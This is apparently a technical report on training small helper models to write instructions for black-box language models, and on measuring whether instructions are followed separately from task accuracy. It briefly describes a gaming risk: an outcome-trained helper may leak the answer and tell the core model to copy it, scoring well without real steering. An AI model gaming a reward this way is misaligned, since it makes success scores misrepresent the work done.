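# Training a helper model to write instructions a black-box model can follow: what control it gives and how to measure executability apart from task success

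## Steering a model that can only be reached through its inputs

Training a small helper model is a way to adapt a large language model that its users cannot change. For each task, the helper writes an instruction, and the large model does the task with that instruction in its input. This is useful because companies sell many of their strongest models through an API, a connection over which a customer sends text and gets text back. The weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds, stay on the company's servers.

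Black-box access means that a user can choose inputs, send them to the model and study the outputs, but nothing more. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) contrasts it with grey-box access, which gives a partial view of the model's inner workings, and white-box access, which includes the weights and the ability to retrain them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) ranks it as the weakest form of access to a trained model. Li, Zhuang and colleagues note in *Matryoshka* (2024) that users of most commercial models cannot see even the logits, the scores a model computes for each possible next word.

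Ordinary training uses gradients, which requires access to the inside of the model. The training program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Someone who sees only the model's outputs cannot do this calculation, so they can steer the model only by changing the prompt, the text that goes in.

A user can write one prompt for all tasks or a new one for each. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) takes the first approach. Its trained model reads ten of the large model's past attempts, writes a single prompt for all later questions, and is not used again. A fixed prompt cannot adapt to each task, so this report focuses on methods that write a new instruction every time. Papers call the small model a guide, advisor, critic or controller, and the large one a core, student, executor or generator. This report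 calls the small trainable model the *helper*, the large fixed one the *core model*, and the text that passes between them the *instruction*.

### One task, two models

Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, give the example of a task to review the horror novel *Frankenstein* for a reader named Matei. Matei likes ten-word reviews, but the task does not mention this.

The helper, a model with seven billion parameters, reads the task and writes an instruction. Before training, it predicted that Matei wanted detailed analysis and specified 500 to 600 words. After training, it specified "about 8-10 words" and included the example "Frankenstein is a well-crafted horror book that is easy to read." The core model, GPT-4o mini, then receives the original task and the instruction, with a prompt to follow the instruction, and writes the review. Formally, the helper samples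 an instruction *z* given the task *x*, and the core model samples an output *y* given *x* and *z*.

In a three-step variant, the core model makes a first attempt, the helper comments on it, and the core model revises. When the core model works as an agent and takes many actions in a row, the helper can write again every few actions. Most of what follows needs only the two-step version.

### How the helper learns

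Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the helper's weights to make worked examples more probable, so someone has to supply those examples. In *Guiding Large Language Models via Directional Stimulus Prompting*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2023) wanted a helper that would hint at what a news summary should mention. They extracted keywords from each article, kept the ones that also appeared in a reference summary, and trained the helper to produce those keywords from the article alone. They concede that a hint that looks right to whoever picked it may not work best on the core model.

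Reinforcement learning needs no example answers, only a reward, which is a number that measures how good the result was. The helper writes an instruction, the core model acts on it, and a program or a person scores the output. Training then makes the instructions that led to high scores more probable. Gradients pass only through the helper. Query access to the core model is enough because that model is in effect part of the reward calculation.

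Most of the recent work uses a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The helper writes several instructions for the same task, and the training program compares each one's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes the helper more likely to write instructions with a positive advantage and less likely to write those with a negative one. For the *Frankenstein* task, Asawa and colleagues set the reward at 1 / (1 + |length − preferred length| / preferred length), which equals 1 for a review of exactly the preferred length and falls towards 0 as the difference from that length grows. Suppose the helper writes four instructions and the core model answers with reviews of the lengths below, which are invented for illustration.

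| Instruction | Length of the resulting review | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 words | 0.91 | +1.48 |
| B | 20 words | 0.50 | +0.24 |
| C | 40 words | 0.25 | −0.51 |
| D | 550 words | 0.02 | −1.22 |

If all four reviews had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the helper would learn nothing from the task, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) points out. The method also needs many calls to the core model. Asawa and colleagues estimate 32,000 for 200 training tasks, 20 passes over them and groups of eight, so they trained the helper with cheap core models and then used it with expensive ones.

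The calculation does not take into account what the instruction asked for. If instruction A had asked for 500 words and the core model had ignored it and written 11, A would still have earned the top advantage. The reward also does not depend on how the core model produced its output. The trained helper's example sentence is 11 words long, so a core model that copied it would score 0.91. This copying is called *leakage*, which means that the instruction contains some or all of the answer and leaves the core model little to carry out. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) warns that on short single-step tasks, the best policy for a helper trained this way may be to solve the task itself and tell the core model to copy the answer.

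Some qualities can't be measured with a formula, so researchers use a language model as a judge. Asawa and colleagues had GPT-5 mini decide whether a review matched a given reading level and used its verdict as the reward. A judge can also evaluate the instruction instead of the output. *EXECTUNE* (Lingam, Golatkar and colleagues, 2026) uses one to score how helpful an instruction is and to catch instructions that give away the answer.

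### From keyword hints to executable instructions

In 2023, Li, Peng and colleagues used a T5 model with at most 750 million parameters as the helper. It wrote hints in a fixed format for each kind of task, such as a list of keywords. In 2024, Li, Zhuang and colleagues introduced a helper that could also split a problem into sub-tasks, draw up a plan or summarise a user's history (published as *Matryoshka Pilot* at NeurIPS 2025). It learned first from guidance written by GPT-4, then from pairs of instructions in which one had worked and the other had failed. Advisor Models (Asawa and colleagues, October 2025; ICML 2026) dropped both the expert examples and the fixed formats, so the helper could write anything and learned from the reward alone. In April 2026, Lingam and colleagues objected that helpers trained in these ways often write instructions the core model cannot use. Their method,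 ExecTune, trains the helper for *executability*, which they describe as the probability that the core model can parse an instruction and follow it successfully. Later work has not generally adopted the term. *AdviSD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adds corrections drawn from failed runs to an outcome reward, and Polezhaev and colleagues train on the outcome alone.

### Three things called control

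Papers in this line speak of steering, guiding, driving and controlling the core model. The words cover three different achievements.

One possible result of steering is *better scores*, meaning that the core model succeeds more often with the instruction than without it. The difference is the *uplift*. Nearly all published results are of this kind, and they leave open how the gain came about. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), small trained critics raised the share of software issues that six coding agents resolved by 5.6% to 16.0%, but intermediate measures, such as how often an agent avoided getting stuck in a loop, did not always improve. Scores can also rise because of leakage, or because an instruction happens to make the core model work more carefully even though the model doesn't follow it.

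*Obedience* means that the output does what the instruction says. Checking it requires comparing the output with the instruction, which a task score does not do. In ExecTune's experiments, for example, the prompt tells the core model that it is "free to use your own approach" if it believes that approach is better. The core model can therefore ignore the instruction without violating the prompt, and a correct answer still counts towards the reported accuracy. Obedience can also go with worse scores, because a core model that faithfully carries out a bad plan will fail.

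The third achievement is *dependable steering*, where the core model follows the instruction even when it would otherwise have done something different. Only this achievement deserves to be called control, and obedience alone does not establish it. One of the ExecTune tasks asks for a function that checks whether every title on a reading list is on a bookshelf. The trained helper suggests Python's set operations or its membership test. Almost any competent programmer would use one or the other without being told, so a program that complies is not evidence that the instruction had any effect. Agrawal and colleagues make the same point with an imagined booking agent that searches for flights reliably but sometimes guesses the passenger's identifier. Advice to look up the passenger first would change this agent's behaviour, while advice on how to search would only describe what it already does.

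The clearest evidence that a model can be good at a task but bad at following instructions about it comes from direct instructions, with no helper involved. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave Qwen3.5 models familiar tasks with an unfamiliar demand: pick a wrong option, report the opposite sentiment, or return twice the answer. They then counted how often each model gave the usual right answer anyway, among the questions it had answered correctly under the normal instruction. On a reading test for middle-school students, the model with two billion parameters scored 81% under the normal instruction. When told to choose a wrong option, it still chose the right one on 98% of the questions it had answered correctly before. For the model with 27 billion parameters, the figure was 4%.

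That experiment probably understates what the models could do. On the reading test, the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning and took the answer from the first word of output, so the models had no room to work out the right option and then avoid it. The core models that people reach through an API are also mostly much larger, though larger models did not always do better. On one set of arithmetic problems, the largest model reverted to the ordinary answer in 18% of the cases it could solve, against 5% for a model a third of its size. Results also varied with wording. On financial sentences, the nine-billion-parameter model's failure rate averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points across three phrasings of the same request. A helper words its request differently for every task, so this sensitivity could make its steering unreliable. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) extends the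 idea to eight kinds of instruction that go against trained habits, including requests for code without comments and for deliberately incorrect answers.

Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs govern a system, supplies stricter definitions. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) calls a model controllable if, for any desired meaning, some prompt leads to it almost surely. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) requires that every output be reachable from every starting text. Both definitions require only that a suitable prompt exist, so a strange string of characters would qualify, whereas a helper's instruction has to work by stating what is wanted. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) come closer to this in *GenCtrl* with a separate requirement, calibration, that the output should track the request. They asked three small models for stories at a stated level of formality and corrected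 them over five turns of dialogue. None of the models could be brought to every level without examples in the request. Two could when given five examples, though they differed in how closely they matched the requested level.

So a rise in scores, however large, is not evidence of obedience, and neither higher scores nor obedience is evidence of dependable steering. From here on, executability means how likely the core model is to carry out a given instruction, whether or not the result is right, so it concerns obedience. This raises the questions of how to measure executability separately from task success, and how much control over the core model a helper gains when it is trained for executability.

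## Published definitions of executability, and why they reduce to accuracy

In February 2026, Liang, Sun and colleagues defined executability for strategies taken from worked solutions, in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*. In April, Lingam and colleagues defined it for the instructions that a trained helper writes. Both groups describe executability as something other than accuracy, but their formulas use the probability that the core model gets the task right.

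### Good execution in ExecTune

In the abstract of ExecTune, executability is a matter of obedience. The formal definition is different. It starts from a variable G, which equals 1 when the core model's execution is "good" and 0 when it is not. For a task *s* and an instruction *z*,

q(s, z) = Pr(G = 1 | s, z)

Lingam and colleagues also average q over everything the helper might write for the task:

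α(s) = average of q(s, z) over the helper's instructions for s

If the helper writes each of two instructions half the time, and the core model succeeds 90% of the time with one and 50% with the other, α is 0.7.

What α measures depends on which outputs count as good, and the paper leaves that to the application. Its two examples are passing tests and earning a reward above some threshold. In the experiments, a program counts as good if it passes its unit tests, and a solution to a problem from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, counts as good if its final answer matches the answer key. With criteria like these, q is the share of correct outputs when the core model has the instruction, and α, averaged over tasks, is the accuracy of the helper and the core model together.

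An invented example shows how much this can differ from whether the core model followed the instruction. Pens come in packs of four, a pack costs $3, and the question is what 20 pens cost. The correct answer is $15, but the helper tells the core model to multiply the number of pens by the price of a pack. If the core model follows this instruction, it answers $60, which counts as a failed execution under q. If it ignores the instruction and works out $15 by itself, that counts as a successful one.

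A short identity, which is not in the paper, makes the relation exact. Let e be the probability that the core model does what the instruction says, which is executability as the previous section defined it. Let p₁ be the success rate when the core model follows the instruction and p₀ the success rate when it does not. Then

q = e · p₁ + (1 − e) · p₀

So q can stand in for e only if the core model always succeeds when it follows the instruction and always fails when it doesn't. If it is right 90% of the time either way, q is 0.9 for every value of e. The second condition looks especially doubtful on GSM8K, where ExecTune's core model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, solves 70.89% of the problems with no instruction.

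### The value-gap theorem on one-step tasks

Lingam and colleagues introduce α to find out when a cheap core model with a helper can match a large, expensive model, which they call the teacher. The *value* of a system is the total reward it can expect on a task. Their Theorem 1 puts a ceiling on the difference in value:

value of teacher − value of helper and core model ≤ 2 · H · R_max · E[1 − α(s)]

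Here H is the number of steps in the task, R_max is the largest reward available at one step, and *s* is the situation the system is in at a given step. The expectation E averages over the situations the teacher passes through, weighting each step equally. Lingam and colleagues conclude that raising α is the way to close the gap.

The following checks are not in the paper. In a one-step task where a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and "good" means correct, the value of the combined system is α. The teacher's value cannot exceed 1, so the gap is at most 1 − α, which is half of what the theorem allows. This holds for any helper, core model and teacher, even if the helper writes random words. On such tasks, the theorem means only that a system with high accuracy cannot be far behind another system in accuracy.

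On GSM8K, ExecTune's combined system answers 93.56% of the problems correctly, which makes 1 − α equal to 0.0644 and the theorem's ceiling 0.129. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the stronger model the paper uses as a reference, scores 90.90%, so the measured gap is −0.027, in the combined system's favor. The theorem holds here, but it would hold for any reference model, because even one with perfect accuracy would lead the combined system by only 0.0644.

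The proof by Lingam and colleagues also assumes that whenever execution is good, the core model's outputs have the same distribution as the teacher's. If good means correct, these numbers contradict the assumption, because every good execution is right, while the teacher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is right only 90.9% of the time. The assumption also implies that good executions are right only as often as the teacher, and bad ones never are, so the combined system could at best equal the teacher, but on GSM8K it did better by 2.7 points. Lingam and colleagues call the assumption a "modeling abstraction", and for one-step tasks the bound holds without it.

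If good execution means faithful following, as the abstract suggests, the theorem's bound is no longer trivial, but its assumption is much harder to believe. The assumption covers every pair of task and instruction, including bad instructions, so a core model that followed a bad instruction to multiply 20 by $3 would have to be acting as the teacher would.

Good execution could also mean doing what the teacher would do. The assumption is then true by definition, and α measures imitation. This reading at least gives the theorem some content and connects it to *imitation learning*, the study of systems trained to copy an expert's actions. Results from that field show that the theorem is wrong for longer tasks.

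### Why the bound fails over many steps

In a constructed example, an agent takes ten steps and can earn a reward of 1 at each. The teacher never makes a mistake and earns 10. The combined system acts exactly as the teacher does, except that at the first step it has a 10% chance of doing something irreversible, such as deleting the database it was supposed to repair. If it does, it earns nothing at that step or any later one. Its average reward is therefore 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the gap is 1.0.

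In this example, α is 0.9 at the first step and 1 at the other nine, so 1 − α averages 0.01 and the theorem's ceiling on the gap is 2 × 10 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.2. The actual gap is five times as large, although the example satisfies every assumption of the theorem, since the system does exactly what the teacher does when execution is good. The same construction with H steps and a first-step risk of δ gives a gap of Hδ and a ceiling of 2δ, so the theorem fails for any number of steps above two.

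The error is in the last line of the proof, which cites a standard bound with a single factor of H. A single factor accounts for the number of steps at which something can go wrong, but one mistake can also cost all the reward that remains. The correct bound can be derived in four steps:

1. In situation *s*, the combined system acts as the teacher would with probability α(s). Run the two side by side and let them take the same action in those cases. They stay together until the first bad execution.
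2. The probability that the first bad execution comes at step *t* is at most the average of 1 − α(s) over the situations the teacher can be in at step *t*.
3. A bad execution can cost the reward of that step and of all later steps, which is never more than H · R_max.
4. Adding up over the steps gives H · R_max times the sum of those averages, and the sum is H times E[1 − α(s)].

The result is

gap ≤ H² · R_max · E[1 − α(s)]

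In the ten-step example, this is 100 × 0.01 = 1.0, which equals the gap, so no smaller multiple of H² would be safe in general.

Error bounds that grow with the square of the task's length, H, are well known in imitation learning. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed such a bound on regret for a system that learns to copy an expert by ordinary supervised learning. The square arises because the system's earlier actions change the situations it meets later. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of H and H²ε, where ε is the learner's average distance from the expert. *Memory-Consistent Neural Networks for Imitation Learning* (2023) restates this result and defines ε as an average over steps and over the situations the expert visits, the same averaging ExecTune uses. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error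 Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, proved the corresponding result for tasks with no fixed end and showed that the square is unavoidable in the worst case. Their example also has a starting state that leads to one of two states the system can never leave.

ExecTune's formula does hold if one bad action never reduces the total reward by more than two steps' worth, because the agent can notice the mistake and repair it. A 2 then replaces one factor of H, giving the published bound. The table compares the two formulas and includes another invented case, in which an agent has a 1% chance of an unrecoverable mistake at each of 50 steps.

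| Case | Average of 1 − α | Actual gap | ExecTune's bound | Bound with H² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, one step | 0.064 | −0.027 | 0.129 | 0.064 |
| 10 steps, 10% risk at the first step only | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 50 steps, 1% risk at every step | 0.01 | 10.9 | 1.0 | 25 |

ExecTune's measurements are unaffected because Lingam and colleagues tested only single-turn tasks, which they list as a limitation. But the problem does affect a rule they derive from the theorem, which is to prefer the cheap system whenever the value of the money saved exceeds the ceiling on the gap. In the ten-step example, a saving worth 0.5 would satisfy the rule even though the system would lose 1.0 in reward.

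### Usage and executability in mathematical reasoning

Liang and colleagues set out to explain why hints taken from correct solutions often fail to help a model and sometimes make it perform worse. They distinguish a strategy's *usage*, meaning how often it appears in successful solutions, from its *executability*, meaning whether it still works when a particular model receives it as guidance. They choose which existing strategies to pass on to the model and do not train a helper to write instructions.

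The dataset contains 4,895 competition problems, each with a human solution and a model solution. A language model typically extracted three to five strategies from each solution, and a set of rules sorted them into 30 types, such as angle chasing, modular arithmetic and case analysis. Human solutions relied more on symmetry and on adding points or lines to a figure, while model solutions relied more on coordinates and equations. The difference was largest in geometry.

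Liang and colleagues then gave each strategy on its own to two small reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and checked the final answers. A strategy's frequency did not predict how well it worked. Case analysis and coordinate set-ups often worked better when they came from a model's solution, while similar triangles and prime factorisation worked better when they came from a human's, even though models use these two less. Liang and colleagues suggest that structural hints help when the right reformulation immediately simplifies the problem, and procedural hints help when the problem requires many explicit operations.

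Their formula for executability, with the letters changed to match ExecTune's, is

U(z | s; m, π) = P(success | s, z, m, π)

where *m* is the model that receives the strategy and *π* is the protocol, which covers the prompt template, the sampling temperature and the length limit. Success means a correct final answer.

The formula does not match the paper's introduction, where a strategy is executable if providing it *increases* the model's chance of a correct solution. Measuring that uplift requires a comparison with the same model working without the strategy, which the formula does not include. Neither version measures whether the model follows the strategy, and Liang and colleagues state that executability does not require the model to imitate it step by step. They do check whether the solutions carried out the strategies on a sample of 100 problems, but U does not include the result.

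The definition's main contribution is the pair of letters after the semicolon, which make executability relative to a given model and prompt. ExecTune's q treats the core model as fixed and leaves out the prompt. Yet the prompt can matter a good deal. Liang and colleagues tell the model to use the strategies as hints for its approach, while ExecTune's prompt leaves the core model free to take a different approach. The same instruction might well score differently under the two prompts. Because executability also depends on the model, it needs to be measured again when a helper trained with a cheap core model is moved to an expensive one, as Asawa and colleagues did.

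Liang and colleagues examined how much executability varies between models by ranking strategies by executability for each model and comparing the rankings. The average rank correlation was 0.84 between models from the same series, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, and 0.76 between models from different series. One strategy, framing a geometry problem around quantities that stay fixed, scored 0.72 in the GPT series and 0.58 in the Qwen series. A ranking made with one model therefore applies fairly well to another, but still needs to be checked on the new model.

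They also measured the gap between usage and executability by taking the absolute difference between the two normalised values for each strategy type, then averaging over types. The gap was 0.238 (95% confidence interval 0.214 to 0.263) for R1-Distill-7B, the weakest of five models, and 0.173 (0.154 to 0.193) for GPT-5.1. The intervals do not overlap, so the gap shrinks with capability but does not disappear. Functional equations remained among the worst areas throughout.

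The level of this measure is harder to interpret than its trend, because how often a strategy appears depends on how often problems call for it. Mathematical induction might be rare in a collection of problems and still work nearly every time it applies. So the measure need not be zero, even for a model that could carry out every strategy perfectly.

### An estimate from three trials

Nobody can observe U directly, so Liang and colleagues estimate it by running the model several times on the same problem with the same strategy. They use a Beta-Binomial estimate, which pulls the observed success rate towards one half as if there had been a few extra trials. With their settings, the extra trials are one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

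estimate = (1 + number of successes) / (2 + number of trials)

The adjustment prevents a strategy that failed once from scoring zero. The default is three trials, so the estimate can only be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8.

This conflicts with another stated setting. To train a network that represents problems and strategies, Liang and colleagues label a pair as a positive example if its estimate is at least 0.5 and as a negative example if it is at most 0.1, and they leave out everything in between. But a strategy that fails all three trials still has an estimate of 0.2, so no pair can count as negative. Reaching 0.1 would take eight failures in eight trials. The training method contrasts each positive example with up to ten negative ones, so the experiments must have departed from the written description somewhere. Perhaps the cut-off applied to the raw success rate, which is zero after three failures.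 The network only supplies features to a later stage, and removing this part of its training lowered Qwen3-14B's scores by between 1.6 and 4.3 points. The inconsistency does not overturn the results, but anyone repeating the work will have to guess at a setting.

Labels based on three trials are also noisy. A strategy with a true success rate of 30% has a 22% chance of succeeding at least twice in three attempts and being labeled executable. But in the paper's own check, on a selection of pairs that included borderline cases, going from three trials to ten changed only 5.8% of the labels, and going to twenty changed 7.1%. The rank correlation with the three-trial estimates was 0.91 at ten trials and 0.89 at twenty. Three trials are probably enough for ranking strategies across a large collection, but less adequate for judging a single one.

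### What selecting by success rate achieves

Liang and colleagues used these estimates to build Selective Strategy Retrieval (SSR). For a new problem, SSR collects candidate strategies from matching categories, strategies that worked on similar problems, and strategies with a similar meaning. A small predictor then estimates U for each candidate, and the model receives up to five of the best as hints. The table gives Qwen3-8B's percentage of correct answers, averaged over five runs. AIME 2025 is a competition for strong secondary-school students, and Apex is a set of problems that even the best models of the time usually failed.

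| Benchmark | No hints | Human strategies only | Model strategies only | SSR | Uplift from SSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HM-ReasoningBench (held-out problems) | 63.80 | 66.00 | 65.40 | 68.60 | 4.80 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.33 | 70.67 | 69.33 | 74.00 | 6.67 |
| Apex | 8.16 | 8.57 | 8.98 | 13.06 | 4.90 |

Two other small models gained between 2.8 and 11.1 points. GPT-4.1 and o3-mini gained roughly 4 to 13 points on AIME 2025 and 2 to 5 on Apex. Some of these gains are modest. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a gain of 6.67 points is two problems. Tree-of-Thoughts, which has the model explore several lines of reasoning and keep the most promising, scored higher than SSR in three of nine comparisons, but it generated about two and a half times as many tokens.

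A strategy's past success seems to provide information that its topic does not. When Liang and colleagues removed the strategies that had worked on similar problems, Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025 fell from 74.00% to 67.33%, the same as with no hints. This is good evidence that U is useful for selecting hints, but it does not show that U measures whether the model can carry them out.

### Easy tasks and usable instructions

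The table also shows the problem with using a success rate to measure executability. If the set of hints for each problem counts as one instruction, the formula for U gives SSR's instructions an average executability of 0.69 on HM-ReasoningBench and 0.13 on Apex. Yet the hints raised the success rate by almost the same amount on both, 4.80 and 4.90 points. Nearly all of the difference in U comes from the difficulty of the problems, because Qwen3-8B could solve 63.80% of the first set without hints and only 8.16% of the second.

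A fixed cut-off makes the confusion worse. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 95% of the time with or without a hint. The hint has a U of 0.95 and passes the 0.5 cut-off. Now suppose another hint raises the success rate on a hard problem from 5% to 45%. This hint fails with a U of 0.45, despite the large improvement. Labels made this way will tend to mark irrelevant hints on easy problems as executable and leave out good hints on hard ones.

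None of this matters when choosing among several instructions for one task, because the unaided success rate is the same for every candidate and subtracting it would not change their order. SSR uses U this way, which may be why the method works despite the definition. It does matter when comparing instructions across tasks or averaging over a type of strategy. The agreement between models on which strategies are executable is based on averages over types of strategy, so part of it may only reflect that some strategies belong to problems all the models find easy.

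Measuring uplift, the comparison described in the paper's introduction, corrects for task difficulty. ExecTune's training reward includes this comparison, penalising instructions that leave the core model worse off, but q does not. *StrategyBench* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses uplift to select its data. One model reads a few solved examples and writes a general strategy for that kind of task, and a second model applies the strategy to new cases. From a large pool of candidates, *StrategyBench* kept 11,993 strategies that did better than showing the second model the examples, then narrowed these to the 7,801 whose improvement was statistically significant.

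Uplift still does not measure how closely a model follows a strategy. Tan and colleagues write that they evaluate a strategy's executability by task performance. In one of their results, a four-billion-parameter model using strategies written by an eight-billion-parameter model got 20.86% of answers right, while an eight-billion-parameter model using them got only 17.74%. These scores are consistent with the larger model paying less attention to the strategies, but also with it following them more closely and the strategies being poor.

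Checking the form of the instruction does not help either, although ExecTune's verbal definition of executability includes being parseable. When Tan and colleagues switched to a looser prompt for writing strategies, the share of strategies in a valid format rose from 22.79% to 57.38%, while the share of correct answers fell from 20.86% to 16.96%. They acknowledge that their evaluation cannot fully determine whether a wrong answer came from an inaccurate strategy or from the receiving model's failure to understand and apply it.

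## Recording following and success separately

Scoring each task separately for following the instruction and for success makes it much clearer why an answer was wrong. Let F be 1 if the core model did what the instruction said and 0 otherwise, and let Y be 1 if the result was right and 0 otherwise. Each task then falls into one of four cells.

The earlier problem about the cost of 20 pens, sold in packs of four at $3 a pack, can illustrate all four combinations of following and success. Suppose the helper now gives good advice by telling the model to divide the number of pens by four and multiply the result by the price of a pack.

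| Core model's work | F | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ÷ 4 = 5, and 5 × $3 = $15 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 ÷ 4 = 5, and 5 × $3 = $18 | 1 | 0 |
| One pen costs $0.75, and 20 × $0.75 = $15 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 × $3 = $60 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the core model took both steps but got the multiplication wrong. This has to count as following, because otherwise F would partly measure accuracy. The same cell includes cases where the core model faithfully carries out a bad instruction.

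Three rates summarise the cells. The following rate, e, is the share of tasks with F = 1. Among those tasks, v is the share with a right answer, and u is the share with a right answer among the rest. Then

accuracy = e · v + (1 − e) · u

This identity has the same form as the one for q in the previous section, but it describes counts over many tasks rather than the chances on a single task. It holds for any data because it only adds the two cells that contain right answers.

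### Two helpers with the same accuracy

The two helpers below are invented. Each writes instructions for 1,000 tasks, and the core model gets 800 of them right.

| | Helper A | Helper B |
|---|---|---|
| Following rate, e | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Success when the core model followed, v | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Success when it did not, u | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| Followed, right | 765 | 198 |
| Followed, wrong | 135 | 102 |
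| Did not follow, right | 35 | 602 |
| Did not follow, wrong | 65 | 98 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |

With helper B, the core model disregards seven in ten instructions, and 602 of its 800 right answers come from those tasks, compared with 35 with helper A. A benchmark that reports only accuracy would still rank the two helpers equal, and so would ExecTune's α if "good execution" means a right answer.

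The cells also suggest where to look for improvement. In 135 of helper A's 200 failures, the core model had followed the instructions, so the fault may lie in the instructions or in the core model's arithmetic. For helper B, the first step is to find out why the core model ignores so much of what it receives.

If helper B's core model followed instructions more often, raising e to 0.90 while v and u stayed the same, task success would be 0.90 × 0.66 + 0.10 × 0.86 = 0.68, a loss of 12 points. This prediction is reliable only if v and u are effects of following and not following the instructions, which they may not be.

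### Why v and u are not causal

The core model may follow instructions more often on easy tasks, where it would do well anyway. Helper A's figures could therefore arise even if following the instructions made no difference. Suppose 800 of Helper A's tasks are easy and 200 are hard, and the core model succeeds on 95% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones whether or not it follows the instructions. Suppose also that it follows them on 780 of the easy tasks and 120 of the hard ones.

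| | Followed | Right | Did not follow | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 780 | 741 | 20 | 19 |
| Hard tasks | 120 | 24 | 80 | 16 |
| All tasks | 900 | 765 | 100 | 35 |

The bottom row matches helper A exactly. So a gap of 50 points between v and u is compatible with instructions that do nothing.

Task difficulty and instruction-following appear to be related in practice. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave 23 reasoning models 420 maths problems with added constraints, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. On average, the models followed the constraints most often on problems from GSM8K, the easiest of the five sources.

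Splitting the tasks by difficulty, for instance by how often the core model solves each one unaided, would expose the problem in the invented example. Running the core model many times on the same task with the same instruction is better, because v and u then describe a single task. Some confounding would remain, since a run that goes wrong early might both abandon the plan and miss the answer. Showing that the instruction caused the result requires changing the instruction and seeing whether the result changes.

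A high following rate also leaves little data for estimating u. In a test of 200 tasks, helper A's core model would depart from the instruction about 20 times. If it answered 7 of those 20 correctly, u would be 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.18 to 0.57.

### Earlier research with two scores

Scoring plans separately for executability and correctness predates most work on trained helpers. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, asked language models for step-by-step plans for household tasks, such as making breakfast, to run in a simulated home called VirtualHome. A plan was *executable* if the simulator could parse every step and no step broke a common-sense condition, such as opening the fridge before taking out the milk. It was *correct* if human raters thought the steps would complete the task. A plan can meet either standard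 without meeting the other. A plan to wander around the house is executable but usually useless, and the simulator may be unable to run a sensible plan written in ordinary English.

| Source of the plan | Executable | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 39.40% | 29.25% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 7.79% | 77.86% |
| GPT-3, with steps translated | 73.05% | 66.13% |
| People | 100% | 70.05% |

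In the third row, a second model replaced each step GPT-3 wrote with a close match from the simulator's list of permitted actions, and GPT-3 continued from there. Executability rose by 65 points, but correctness fell by almost 12. The first row shows that a weak model can score well on executability alone. Huang and colleagues found that most of the executable plans from smaller models repeated the example plan in the prompt, which was for a different task.

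When a plan runs in a simulator, executability is a property of the plan, because the simulator either runs a valid step or reports an error. A language model can fail to follow even a clear instruction, so F (following) has to be measured from the core model's output.

Fu and colleagues' benchmark, MathIF, is closer to what a helper needs. It uses a program to score whether responses obey the constraints, and checks the final answer separately. Qwen3-14B was the most obedient model, yet it satisfied every constraint on only 50.71% of the problems and answered 64.29% correctly. The paper also sorts four models' responses into the four cells used here. Responses that were both correct and obedient were less common than those that were correct but disobedient, and less common than those that were obedient but incorrect. Fu and colleagues read this as a sign that models often sacrifice one goal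 for the other.

The cell sizes alone do not support that reading. Qwen3-0.6B, one of the four models, followed all constraints on 27.86% of problems and answered 32.14% correctly. If the two were independent, it would do both on about 9% of problems, answer correctly without following all constraints on 23%, and follow all constraints without answering correctly on 19%. The joint cell would therefore be the smallest of the three even without any conflict. The same is true of any model that scores below 50% on both measures, as three of the four do. Comparing v with u would be a better test.

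A separate experiment in the paper provides stronger evidence that obedience and accuracy conflict. The researchers extended each model's reasoning and repeated the constraints at the end of it. Qwen3-32B's obedience rose from 43.81% to 59.29%, while its accuracy fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. Two smaller models also became more obedient and less accurate. It is doubtful that this carries over to helpers, because a helper's instruction is supposed to help solve the problem, and a constraint such as a ban on commas does nothing to solve a maths problem.

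MathIF also shows why the rule for F should be set in advance when an instruction has several parts. Qwen3-14B met every constraint on 50.71% of problems, and on average it met 67.06% of the constraints in a problem. Either figure could serve as a following rate, but the first falls as instructions get longer.

### Scoring F, from parsers to human labels

The easiest check to run is a format parser, a program that checks whether an instruction is well formed. ExecTune uses one during training to confirm that the helper has put its strategy between the expected markers. The black-box model can follow an instruction only if the pipeline can find it and pass it on, so the parser tests a precondition for following. But like ExecTune's judge of instruction quality, the parser examines only what the helper wrote, so it cannot determine F.

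A program can score F directly when the instruction concerns something countable or searchable. All 15 of MathIF's constraints are of this kind, covering length, language, keywords, punctuation and fixed opening or closing phrases. When the output is code, a program can also check the method used. *CIFE* (2025) includes a requirement to avoid built-in sorting functions. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) pairs its constraints, some of which concern the type of algorithm, with validation scripts. For the ExecTune task about titles on a bookshelf, a short script could check whether the program used set operations or a membership test.

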